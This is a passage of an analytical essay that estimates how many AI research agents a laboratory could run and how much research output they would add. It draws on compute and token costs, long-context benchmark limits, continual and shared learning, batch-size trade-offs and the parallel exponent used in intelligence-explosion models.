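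Dividing the chips' total computing power by a brain's assumes that a machine needs as much computing power as a brain to do a person's work. Forecasters can apply this method to machines that nobody has built yet, but the result depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for the brain. If the true figure were 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, the same chips would match 11.6 million brains, more than Epoch AI's median.

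The token method is based on what a real model used on real tasks, so it is the better guide for work that models can already do. For an agent able to do a researcher's entire job, it could easily overestimate the number of copies, because such an agent might need a larger model or many more tokens for the hardest parts. The brain-based figure is a reasonable low estimate for that agent, though the true number could be lower.

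### More chips and lower prices in 2026

Epoch AI has since improved its estimates of who uses how many chips. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the specifications of its chips turn those figures into H100 equivalents. For the other companies, the evidence includes financial filings, analysts' estimates and studies of individual data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these totals for December 2025:

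| Laboratory | H100 equivalents, median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between inference and research in 2025, leaving about 870,000 H100 equivalents for inference, 1.8 times the number in the October count. With everything else unchanged, the estimate rises from 7 million workers to about 13 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that OpenAI's computing power will grow about fourfold again in 2026, which would bring the estimate to around 50 million workers by the end of the year.

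That kind of growth can't last long unless the whole industry speeds up. OpenAI had perhaps 10 to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and the world total roughly tripled that year. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% and keep quadrupling their holdings each year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production.

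H100 equivalents measure arithmetic, but memory often limits how many agents a chip can serve. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, written for Epoch AI, Li reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the result, says the year ended in the second quarter of 2026. It adds that one of Nvidia's GB300 chips can in theory serve eight times as many agent requests as the older H200. In a test with a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half of its calculated output. The next generation should improve on the GB300 by a factor of only about 2.2, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow.

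Memory supply can also be used to estimate how many agents could run worldwide. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from forecast shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, because its supply limits how many chips the industry can make. Li and Bye convert the shipments for 2025 to 2027 into an equivalent number of GB300s and estimate how many agents those could serve. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models, or billions on efficient open ones. Slow construction could delay when all this hardware comes into use.

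As prices fall, a given budget can buy more AI workers. In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance had dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. They used five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues had estimated a 5- to 10-fold drop each year. An earlier Epoch AI estimate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance, and the steepest drops were all recent, so the newer, narrower estimates look safer to rely on.

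Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the fall in prices. Epoch AI finds that chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. If prices fall 13-fold in a year, a factor of nearly nine must come from better models, better software and competition between sellers. A forecaster who has already counted new chips in H100 equivalents should multiply by about nine rather than 13, to avoid counting better hardware twice.

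The number of AI workers a company can run at a fixed skill level can still grow very quickly. OpenAI's spending on computing triples each year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A company that tripled its budget while prices fell 13-fold could run 39 times as many of these workers a year later, or 15 to 30 times as many if prices fell at the rates Gundlach and colleagues found.

Laboratories rarely want last year's level of performance, though. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, much of the progress on benchmarks has come from models that cost more to run. If a company always uses its newest model, the number of copies it can run may grow no faster than its supply of chips. The hourly price of renting chips also rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, even though the price of a fixed level of performance has been falling. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity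 to produce tokens grows 3.4-fold a year and demand around tenfold, and it expects access to the best models to become more expensive if that continues.

### Many slow copies or fewer fast ones

The number of copies also depends on how fast each has to run. *Is a compute crunch coming?* includes a formula for one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, where each copy reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000. Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 test runs and found that the chips reached 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. With these corrections, the formula becomes approximately

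milliseconds to write 1,000 tokens = 5,000 + max( 2.3b , 2,900 + 1.7b )

where b is the number of copies. The first term in the brackets is the time for arithmetic and the second the time to move data. For different values of b this gives:

| Copies on the rack | Tokens a second for each | Total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 36 | 360,000 |
| 4,000 | 68 | 270,000 |
| 1,000 | 104 | 104,000 |
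| 100 | 124 | 12,000 |

Cutting the number of copies from 10,000 to 4,000 gives each copy 2.5 times as much hardware and nearly doubles its speed. Cutting the number again to 1,000 gives each copy four times as much hardware but only about 50% more speed. Shulman and Bostrom expected this pattern, in which the hardware each copy needs rises roughly in proportion to its speed at first and more steeply near the limits of the technology. Speculative decoding, which the table doesn't include, would help most in the lower rows, where moving data takes up more of the time.

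The top row suits a laboratory with 10,000 small programs to test. A laboratory with one long proof to finish would pay for speed or move the work to specialised chips.

The amount of text each copy processes at once matters even more. Epoch AI estimates that the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could generate 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 if each request contained 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000. If each digital worker generates 0.8 to 8 million tokens per working day, the chips could run 5 to 54 million workers with the longer requests and 40 times as many with the shorter ones. Agents on long research tasks typically make requests closer to the longer length.

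Estimates that give only a number of copies are therefore hard to compare. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, predicts that a leading company will use 6% of its computing power at the end of 2027 to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. At 500 words a second each, the copies would write about 58 trillion tokens a day if they never stopped. By the task-based conversion, those million copies would equal 7 to 72 million digital workers. Direct measurements may soon replace some of this arithmetic. A benchmark from Artificial Analysis replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed for each megawatt of power.

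### A hypothetical laboratory

Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 researchers uses 1.9 trillion tokens a day on research agents, a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for all of OpenAI in 2025. If each digital worker uses 8 million tokens per working day, that is enough for about 240,000 digital workers, or 240 per human researcher. If each uses 0.8 million, it is enough for about 2.4 million, or 2,400 per researcher.

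The number of separate copies can be smaller than the number of agents. One copy that writes 100 tokens a second nonstop produces 8.6 million tokens a day, so about 220,000 copies would use up the budget. Each would do between one and eleven human working days' worth of work every 24 hours. At 750 tokens a second, about 29,000 copies would produce the same total, though running them at that speed on ordinary chips would take far more hardware.

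A company could afford this today. Scaling Epoch AI's count proportionally gives about 48,000 H100 equivalents for the agents, while the largest known data centre has 1.5 million. The tokens would cost $19 million a day, or about $7 billion a year, at the $10 per million that Epoch AI used for GPT-5's output. A laboratory running its own model would pay for chips instead, at about $840 million a year if an H100 costs the $2 an hour Erdil assumed.

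The figure of 240,000 to 2.4 million workers assumes agents that can do a researcher's whole job, which no current system can. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tested six models on real tasks from its own work. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its AI capabilities index. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. With models like these, the laboratory would have a vast supply of labour for some parts of research but would still depend on its 1,000 people for the rest.

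## Judging what larger memory and shared learning add

The estimate of 240,000 to 2.4 million digital workers at the laboratory is based on measurements of GPT-5 on software tasks that take a person about an hour. It already includes any benefit from the model's memory, since a model that remembered less would have used more tokens or failed. Adding a bonus for superior memory would count that benefit twice.

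Research projects take months, though, and two differences between people and models matter more over months than over an hour. People learn from their work as they go, which today's models mostly can't do, but copies of a model can share what they know in ways people can't. A forecaster has to judge how much these differences raise or lower each worker's output on long projects.

### How much of a long text a model can use

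A person reading at 300 words a minute would need 42 hours to read a full context window of a million tokens. They would then have about four chunks in mind, a rough memory of the rest, and some notes, whereas the model has every word available at every step. This is a large advantage for looking things up, and leading models now score close to 100% on tests that require finding an answer in a very long text.

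Models do much worse when they have to work the answer out from the whole text. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Some of the tasks require *state tracking*, which means working out how things stand after many changes. In one, the text describes 100 tables, each with five cups and three hidden balls, and then lists many swaps. The model has to say where the balls on one table ended up. A person with pen and paper can usually do this perfectly. At 512,000 tokens, leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google often did no better than a simple guess on this task and two similar ones.

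Other tasks require *pattern learning*, or predicting a new case from many earlier ones. A model might see hundreds of a chess player's moves and have to predict the next one in an unfamiliar position. Strong models improved at first as the text grew, then got worse, even though longer inputs contain more examples and should help. One open model, GPT-OSS-120B, inferred a rule from two examples of market data in which the answer matched the last number in the row. It applied that rule without using the remaining examples and got the answer wrong. Across the benchmark, some models lost as much as 80% of their score between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

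Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve the tracking tasks with code. A working agent could write a short program to follow the cups, so these scores understate what it could do on well-structured problems. They made this rule because many real jobs are too loosely structured for a program. For instance, no simple script can do the work of an agent running forty experiments, which has to notice that a result from last week undermines an assumption in three of the others.

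The drop depends on the task as well as the length, as these results show:

| Task | Model | Score on shorter text | Score on longer text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions surrounded by irrelevant text | Llama 3.1 70B | 98.5% (none added) | 98% (15,000 words) |
| Finding a stated fact | Gemma 4 31B | 100% (8,000 tokens) | 99% (128,000) |
| Telling near-identical passages apart | Gemma 4 31B | 91% (8,000) | 63% (128,000) |
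| Following links through a network | Gemma 4 31B | 75% (8,000) | 43% (128,000) |
| Questions about documents | GLM 4.5 Air | 92% (32,000) | 72% (128,000) |

The Llama result comes from *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation* (2026), and the three results for Gemma, an open Google model, come from Yen and colleagues. The last row is from *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), which also found that most models invented more answers as the text grew. When asked about things the documents never mentioned, Llama 3.3 70B made up answers 42% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 54% at 128,000.

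*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic tasks at about 128,000 tokens while making the questions harder. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 were among the models tested. Several did well on the easy versions, and all did far worse on the hard ones. In *General Decision Models* (2026), accuracy also depended on where the evidence was, and all three models tested were least accurate when it was near the middle of the text.

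Agents have the same problem. According to *LOCA-bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of tasks when the description of its surroundings took up 8,000 tokens, and most models completed over 70%. Accuracy fell quickly as the descriptions grew. When the material exceeded the context window, the system cut the oldest part, and agents had to repeat earlier searches to get it back.

Chips can also run far fewer copies of a model at once when requests are long. A laboratory that fills every copy's context window therefore loses most of the copies it could otherwise run, and the memory it gains is reliable mainly for looking things up.

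### Knowledge stored in the weights

Language models store facts in their weights, not in a separate list. Each layer gathers information from earlier words, then passes the result through a large block of weights that responds to particular patterns and adds whatever training has associated with them. When a model processes "The Space Needle is in the city of", some of those blocks respond to the name and add information that makes "Seattle" the likely next word.

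In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues tested where this happens. They scrambled a model's internal signals for the subject of a sentence until it could no longer give the right answer, then restored the signals piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. The blocks in the middle layers mattered most. By altering the weights of one such block, they could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when they rephrased the question. Each fact involves many weights, and each weight helps to store many facts, which is a problem when adding a new fact.

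In a 2024 paper on knowledge capacity, part of their *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much information small language models can store. They trained the models on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. The models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. In *How much do language models memorize?*, from 2025, Morris and colleagues used random strings instead and measured 3.6 bits per weight.

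At 2 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights could hold 2 trillion bits, about 2,000 times Bostrom's figure of a billion bits for a person. That figure is very rough, but even if it were ten times too low, the model could still hold about 200 times as much as a person. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, similarly says in the abstract of the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* that large chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

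Someone who hears once that a colleague has moved to Lisbon will probably remember it, but a model may need dozens or hundreds of repetitions in training to learn a fact. Its weights are therefore a poor store for a recent result from a single laboratory, though they hold widely repeated knowledge well.

### Learning that lasts

After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed. One reason is cost. Providers save money by serving users in batches, and they would lose much of that saving if each user's copy had very different weights. Another reason is *catastrophic forgetting*. Each weight helps to store many things, so changing it to learn something new can damage what the model learned earlier. Researchers described the problem in 1989 and have only partly solved it.

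*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) gives a compact way to describe the options:

(θ<sub>n+1</sub>, s<sub>n+1</sub>) = U<sub>n</sub>(θ<sub>n</sub>, s<sub>n</sub>, e<sub>n</sub>)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for everything the system keeps outside them (such as notes and saved procedures), e for its latest experience, and U for the rule that turns experience into changes. A person's brain changes constantly with experience, but in most current agents θ never changes, so the agent learns only by editing its notes and rereading them later.

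The exam tests how well that works. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks. Each task is a series of five assignments in one job, and the later assignments draw on knowledge from the earlier ones. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The best of 17 systems, Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7% of all assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. Letting agents see their mistakes and try once more raised the typical system's score by only 5.3 percentage points.

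Those totals understate how well agents did on the assignments they reached, because one failure ends a series. An agent that passed three in four of the assignments it reached would finish about 24% of the series and pass about 46% of all assignments, very close to the best system's results. The scores also don't separate learning from ability, and there is no human score for comparison. These scores are fair evidence that agents aren't yet dependable over a sequence of related jobs, but weaker evidence about how much of this comes from failing to learn.

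In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by measuring how much each system gained from experience. Agents often read too much into their latest observation or failed to reuse what they had learned. Special memory systems didn't help, and leaving the earlier work in the context window gave better results.

Stored notes can still help an agent, especially when another model wrote them. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent built on Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts with no memory, 10.3% with a store of its own experience and 17.0% with a store of instructions. With a store built by Anthropic's Sonnet, it succeeded in 28.9%. However, the agent retained only 65% of the solutions it had already found when it used the instructions, compared with 88% when it used experience alone.

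Other groups have tried updating the weights themselves. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several methods on a sequence of changing tasks. Methods that only rewrote the model's instructions adapted quickly to each new stage but did worse on later ones. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely, handled changing facts best, though errors in the success signal easily disrupted it. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a service that retrains an agent while people use it, mixing old experiences with new ones. The retrained agent forgot less than one that relied on its context window, and what it learned carried over better to later tasks. They tested it on a single task, so we don't yet know whether the approach works widely.

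People still have the advantage in learning on the job. A new employee who takes three months to learn how a company works keeps that knowledge for years and adds to it without losing earlier skills. None of the systems tested in 2026 comes close to doing this reliably across a whole job.

### How copies pass on what they learn

Griffiths's communication limit implies that what one person learns reaches others only when that person explains it. Developers, by contrast, can transfer what a model learns directly between copies, in three main ways.

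During training, thousands of chips each run the same model on different data. Each chip calculates an adjustment to every weight, the chips average their adjustments, and all of them apply the result. After each round, every copy of the model has learned from the data processed on all the chips. Genewein and colleagues point out that this needs near-identical models, since an adjustment to one network's weights can't be used in a network with a different layout.

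Developers can copy a model's weights to new machines after training, but this overwrites whatever the receiving system had learned. If two copies have each spent a month learning different things in their weights, replacing the first copy's weights with the second's erases what the first had learned that month.

Developers can also save records of many copies at work and train the next version on them. This works across different models, and it lets developers discard failures before training. Genewein and colleagues warn that watching someone else act may not be enough to learn how to decide. A model that learns from a doctor's prescriptions but never sees the test results that prompted them may learn which drugs the doctor favours without learning when to give them. Records of AI agents are less prone to this problem because they can include everything the agent read before it acted.

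The hypothetical laboratory would have plenty of such records. Its agents would write 1.9 trillion tokens a day, so in about eight days they would match the 15.6 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, while writing takes about two. Training on a day's records would therefore take about three times the computation used to produce them, so the laboratory would have to select the most useful ones.

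### Hinton's comparison with speech

Hinton has made the best-known argument about the value of this kind of sharing. He says brains are analogue devices that learn to exploit the quirks of their own hardware. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, an abstract for a talk at MIT, Hinton (2023) calls this kind of computation mortal because the knowledge dies with the hardware. Another brain can acquire that knowledge only by learning to imitate what the first one does, and "education is a slow and painful process". Digital computers behave identically, so the same weights work on all of them and copies of a model can share what they learn by averaging.

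The Bristol abstract puts the advantage at "millions of times". In *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, an interview excerpt on CEOInterviews, Hinton says that copies with a trillion connections exchange something like a trillion bits each time they average their weights. A person speaking at the usual rate of 39 bits a second would need about 800 years to say that much.

However, the number of bits that chips send during training differs from the number the model learns, as Llama 3.1 405B shows. Meta trained the model in about a million rounds of averaging. If each of its 405 billion weights holds 2 bits, the model retained an average of about 800,000 bits per round, as much information as nearly six hours of speech. Each round took around six seconds on Meta's 16,000 H100s. By this rough measure, averaging passed on lasting knowledge a few thousand times as fast as speech, and most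 of the data the chips exchanged added nothing permanent to the model.

Copying a model with a trillion weights to a new site in a little over an hour transfers information about six million times as fast as speech, even if each weight holds only one useful bit. Hinton's figure of millions is therefore reasonable for setting up new copies of a finished model, but probably too high for pooling new experience among existing ones. Both comparisons also count only the raw bits in speech. A sentence such as "the sensor was unplugged" contains very few bits, but it can save a listener a week of work because the listener already knows so much.

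### AlphaGo Zero and many lifetimes of practice

The clearest historical case of shared learning is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind described in 2017. Silver and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the program started with only the rules and random play, then played 4.9 million games against itself over three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

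A devoted player who managed five games a day for fifty years would play about 91,000. AlphaGo Zero played more than 50 times that many in three days. It averaged 19 games a second. Each move took about 0.4 seconds, so a game of 200 moves lasted around 80 seconds, and roughly 1,500 games were running at any moment. High speed and many copies both helped, but they would not have been enough without shared learning. All the games fed one network, which trained on batches of 2,048 positions drawn from recent play. Every thousand training steps, the researchers had the latest network play 400 games against the best so far. If the latest network won more than 55% of them, it was used for all the games from then on.

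By the same figures, AlphaGo Zero needed nearly 2.5 million games, or about 27 lifetimes of play, to pass the version that beat Lee, assuming it played at a steady rate. Lee had come fairly close to that level in well under one lifetime, but he had help that AlphaGo Zero lacked. Griffiths notes that human players can draw on what earlier generations wrote about the game.

Go suits this kind of training unusually well because a computer can simulate the game perfectly from its rules. It can calculate the exact result of any move almost instantly, try a line of play and take it back, and determine with certainty who won. Few other subjects offer all of that. If each trial were a one-day laboratory experiment and a thousand could run at once, 4.9 million trials would take over 13 years.

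In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk (*Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*), Hinton says that mathematics is also partly a closed world of this kind, because a program can propose a statement and then try to prove it. Software can check proofs line by line, playing the role that the rules play in Go. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that an OpenAI system generated, many of them in Lean, a language that allows such checking. Code with good tests is a looser example, but there is no such checker for a theory of why a company's sales fell.

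### When more parallel experience stops helping

Even with a perfect simulator, running more copies speeds up learning only to a point. Each example gives a slightly different change to the weights, and much of the difference is noise. Averaging over a larger batch cancels more of the noise, but once the average points clearly in the right direction, further examples add little. Because the best direction changes as the weights move, the model still has to take a limited step and then work out the next one. Extra copies can't replace these steps, since each one starts from the weights the previous step produced.

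In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, from 2018, McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues showed that two simple formulas describe the trade-off well:

steps needed = S<sub>min</sub> × (1 + B<sub>c</sub> / B)

examples needed = E<sub>min</sub> × (1 + B / B<sub>c</sub>)

B is the number of examples in each batch. S<sub>min</sub> is the fewest steps that could be enough, and E<sub>min</sub> is the fewest examples. B<sub>c</sub> is the *critical batch size*, roughly the variance of the suggestions across examples divided by the squared length of their average. The noisier the examples, the larger the batch worth using.

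| Batch size | Steps, as a multiple of the minimum | Examples, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 11 | 1.1 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times critical | 1.1 | 11 |
| A hundred times critical | 1.01 | 101 |

Going from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size reduces the number of training steps needed by a factor of 5.5. Going from there to a hundred times the critical size doesn't quite halve the number of steps, and it uses 50 times as many examples. In the experiments, the critical size was small for recognising handwritten digits but in the millions for the video game Dota 2, and it tended to grow as training went on. Hard problems can therefore make use of a great deal of parallel experience, though only a finite amount.

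Suppose that in each round, the laboratory's 220,000 copies each finish one task, then pool what they learned in a single update. If the critical batch size for this work were 10,000 tasks, 10,000 copies would need twice the minimum number of rounds, and all 220,000 would need 1.05 times the minimum. Using 22 times as many copies would make learning only 1.9 times as fast. The laboratory would do better to split the copies among several subjects, or to use its chips to finish each round sooner.

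### How much data a machine needs

Llama 3.1 was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or nearly 12 trillion words. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on amounts of text closer to what children get, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama 3.1 had over 100,000 times as many. It learned far more facts than any 13-year-old knows, but the difference in words is still striking given how well a teenager reasons about everyday situations.

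In the interview with Mounk, Hinton attributes the gap to the different problems that brains and models have to solve. A person lives for about two billion seconds and has around 100 trillion connections, so the brain has little experience relative to its number of connections. The largest models have about a trillion connections and learn from trillions of examples. Their training method is good at fitting a lot of experience into relatively few connections, and the brain may use a different method that is better at learning from little experience.

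Counting only words may make models look less efficient than they are compared with children. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in a billion bits a second. At that rate, a 13-year-old has taken in roughly a thousand times as many raw bits as Llama 3.1's training text contained. Griffiths adds that evolution may have done some of the learning in advance, much as pretraining does for a model. Neither point fully explains why children need so many fewer words than models do. Children born blind learn to talk without vision, the largest source of sensory data, and evolution could hardly have prepared anyone for calculus or contract law.

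Genewein and colleagues report N. Lawrence's argument that the limits on human communication are useful. People can take in and pass on so little information that they have to form compact, general ideas about the world, while a machine that can absorb everything may never need to. Training on human writing seems to give models many of those ideas, but Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear whether that is enough.

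Pooling experience speeds up learning only if the copies have enough different experiences to pool. A thousand copies can read a million patient records at once, but if a disease affects only forty people, they have just those forty cases to learn from. Much of frontier AI research also offers few examples, since a company may carry out only a few of its largest training runs each year, and each can differ from the last in several ways. The pattern-learning results above suggest that current models don't make up for scarce data by drawing better conclusions from each example.

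### A value for the laboratory

The worked example represents memory and shared learning as a single multiplier on each worker's output over long projects. Suppose human researchers spend a third of their time on meetings, reading and training new staff to learn things a colleague already knows, while AI copies that share notes and files spend only a twentieth. The copies then have 95% of their time for new work, compared with 67% for the humans, which gives a multiplier of about 1.4.

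But copies that don't retain what they learn will lose track of long projects and redo work. If this wastes 30% of their effort, almost all of the gain disappears, since 1.4 times 0.7 is about 1.

These shares are guesses, and better estimates should replace them. The multiplier would be about 1.3 if copies wasted only a tenth of their effort, and under 0.6 if they wasted 60%. A multiplier of 1, with a range from about 0.5 to 1.5, seems reasonable for systems like those of 2026. At 1, the laboratory still has the 240,000 to 2.4 million workers it started with. Reliable continual learning would justify a higher value, because each copy would keep what it learned and could share it with the others.

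## Discounting for copies that repeat each other's work and mistakes

The hypothetical laboratory has 240 to 2,400 times the labour of its 1,000 human researchers. Its research output would increase by a smaller factor, because many copies would repeat work others had already done or wait for results they needed before starting.

A single worker a thousand times faster than a person would lose much less to repeated work and mistakes. In one day it could do a thousand people's daily tasks one after another, knowing the result of each before starting the next. But a thousand people can't always do in a day what the fast worker can. If a project has a thousand one-day steps, each depending on the one before, the fast worker finishes in a day, while the thousand people need nearly three years.

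Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with ordinary production. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice, but two research teams that do the same work produce one discovery and a worthless duplicate. Some research also has to happen in order. No number of engineers joining a robot factory today could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

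Passing work between copies also takes effort. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law, a 1975 rule from software engineering that the effort spent on communication grows with the square of a team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs, while the laboratory's 220,000 copies would form 24 billion. Having every copy talk to every other would be impractical, but if each one reports only to a supervisor, the rest receive its findings as summaries, which leave things out.

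### The parallel exponent

Growth models combine these losses in the parallel exponent, λ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the usual equation:

rate of progress = δ × R<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>

R is the amount of research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, δ is a constant, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If λ, the exponent on R, is 0.5, doubling research effort raises the rate of progress by only 41%. Economists call this shortfall the "stepping on toes" effect.

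It is hard to measure λ from history. The number of researchers and the level of technology have both risen for decades, so disappointing progress could mean that researchers duplicate each other's work or that the easy ideas have run out. When growth is steady, technology in the model grows λ/β times as fast as the research workforce, so we can estimate only λ/β from the data, not λ or β separately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an estimate of 3.1 for β, which covers the whole economy from 1930 to 2015 and assumes that λ is 1. If λ were 0.75, the same data would put β at about 2.3.

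A forecast of steady growth depends only on the ratio, so this uncertainty has little effect on it. The uncertainty matters much more when the workforce suddenly grows 240-fold, because technology has had no time to change and the immediate effect depends on λ alone.

The best-known figure for AI research is 0.6, from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In one of its calculations, a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. The 30-fold rise in numbers counts as 30<sup>0.6</sup>, or 7.7, while the 30-fold rise in speed counts in full. Forethought then takes the square root of both because computing power for experiments is limited. The extra numbers therefore multiply software progress by 2.8, and the extra speed multiplies it by 5.5.

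Forethought acknowledges that its inputs are rough. Its simulations let the exponent on parallel labour vary by a factor of two in each direction, so λ could range from 0.3 to 1.2 if the allowance for experiments stays the same. A value above 1 would mean that extra researchers help one another more than they get in each other's way.

For the laboratory, the choice of λ matters more than the tenfold uncertainty about how many workers it has:

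| λ | Research output with 240 times the labour | With 2,400 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 15 times | 49 times |
| 0.6 | 27 times | 107 times |
| 0.75 | 61 times | 343 times |
| 1 | 240 times | 2,400 times |

The worked example uses 0.5, slightly below Forethought's figure, because copies of one model are more alike than human colleagues are. With this value, the laboratory produces 15 to 49 times its former research output, before accounting for experiments.

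That calculation treats all the labour as parallel, which understates the gain if the copies are fast. Suppose 29,000 copies, each writing 750 tokens a second, do the work of 240,000 people, the lower total. Each copy then does the work of about 8.3 people. If λ applies only to the 29-fold rise in numbers, the gain is 5.4 times 8.3, or about 45, compared with 15.

Treating λ as constant is a convenient assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) allows it to change, and there are good reasons to expect it to fall as a workforce grows. Trammell argues that a field can usefully employ only so many researchers at any given time, and that only better methods of dividing and combining work can raise that limit. Beyond the limit, λ is effectively zero.

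*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a milder possibility, in which progress rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Going from 1,000 researchers to 240,000 would then make progress only 1.8 times as fast, and going to 2.4 million would make it 2.1 times as fast. Assuming that λ stays constant up to such numbers is a long extrapolation.

Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question and proposes an experiment. They would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. This would separate the slowdown caused by crowding from the slowdown caused by new ideas getting harder to find, which can't be done with historical data.

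### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99%.

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had a DeepSeek coding model try to repair real software faults up to 250 times each. One attempt per fault repaired 15.9% of them. With 250 attempts per fault, at least one attempt worked for 56% of them. If every fault had the same 15.9% chance of being repaired on each attempt, 250 attempts would have repaired practically all of them. The model evidently had almost no chance on many of the faults, so its repeated attempts at those kept failing.

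250 times the labour therefore produced 3.5 times as many repairs, an exponent of about 0.23. This is a low estimate of λ, because the attempts shared no information and no score can exceed 100%. Copies that shared information about failed attempts should do better.

A person or a program also has to identify the attempt that worked. For software, automated tests can do this. For mathematics problems without an automatic checker, Brown and colleagues tried either choosing the most common answer or having another model score the candidates. Both methods stopped improving after several hundred attempts, even though further attempts kept producing correct answers to more problems.

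### One agent against several on the same budget

Teams of agents often beat single agents in published comparisons, but they also tend to use more tokens. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave teams and single agents the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. They tested four models on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

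The single agent had the whole budget. In the sequential team, a planner split each question into steps, workers took the steps in turn and passed messages forward, and a final agent wrote the answer. In the debate, two agents answered separately and criticised each other. In the ensemble, several agents answered independently and a judge picked one answer. The average scores were:

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Ensemble |
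|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

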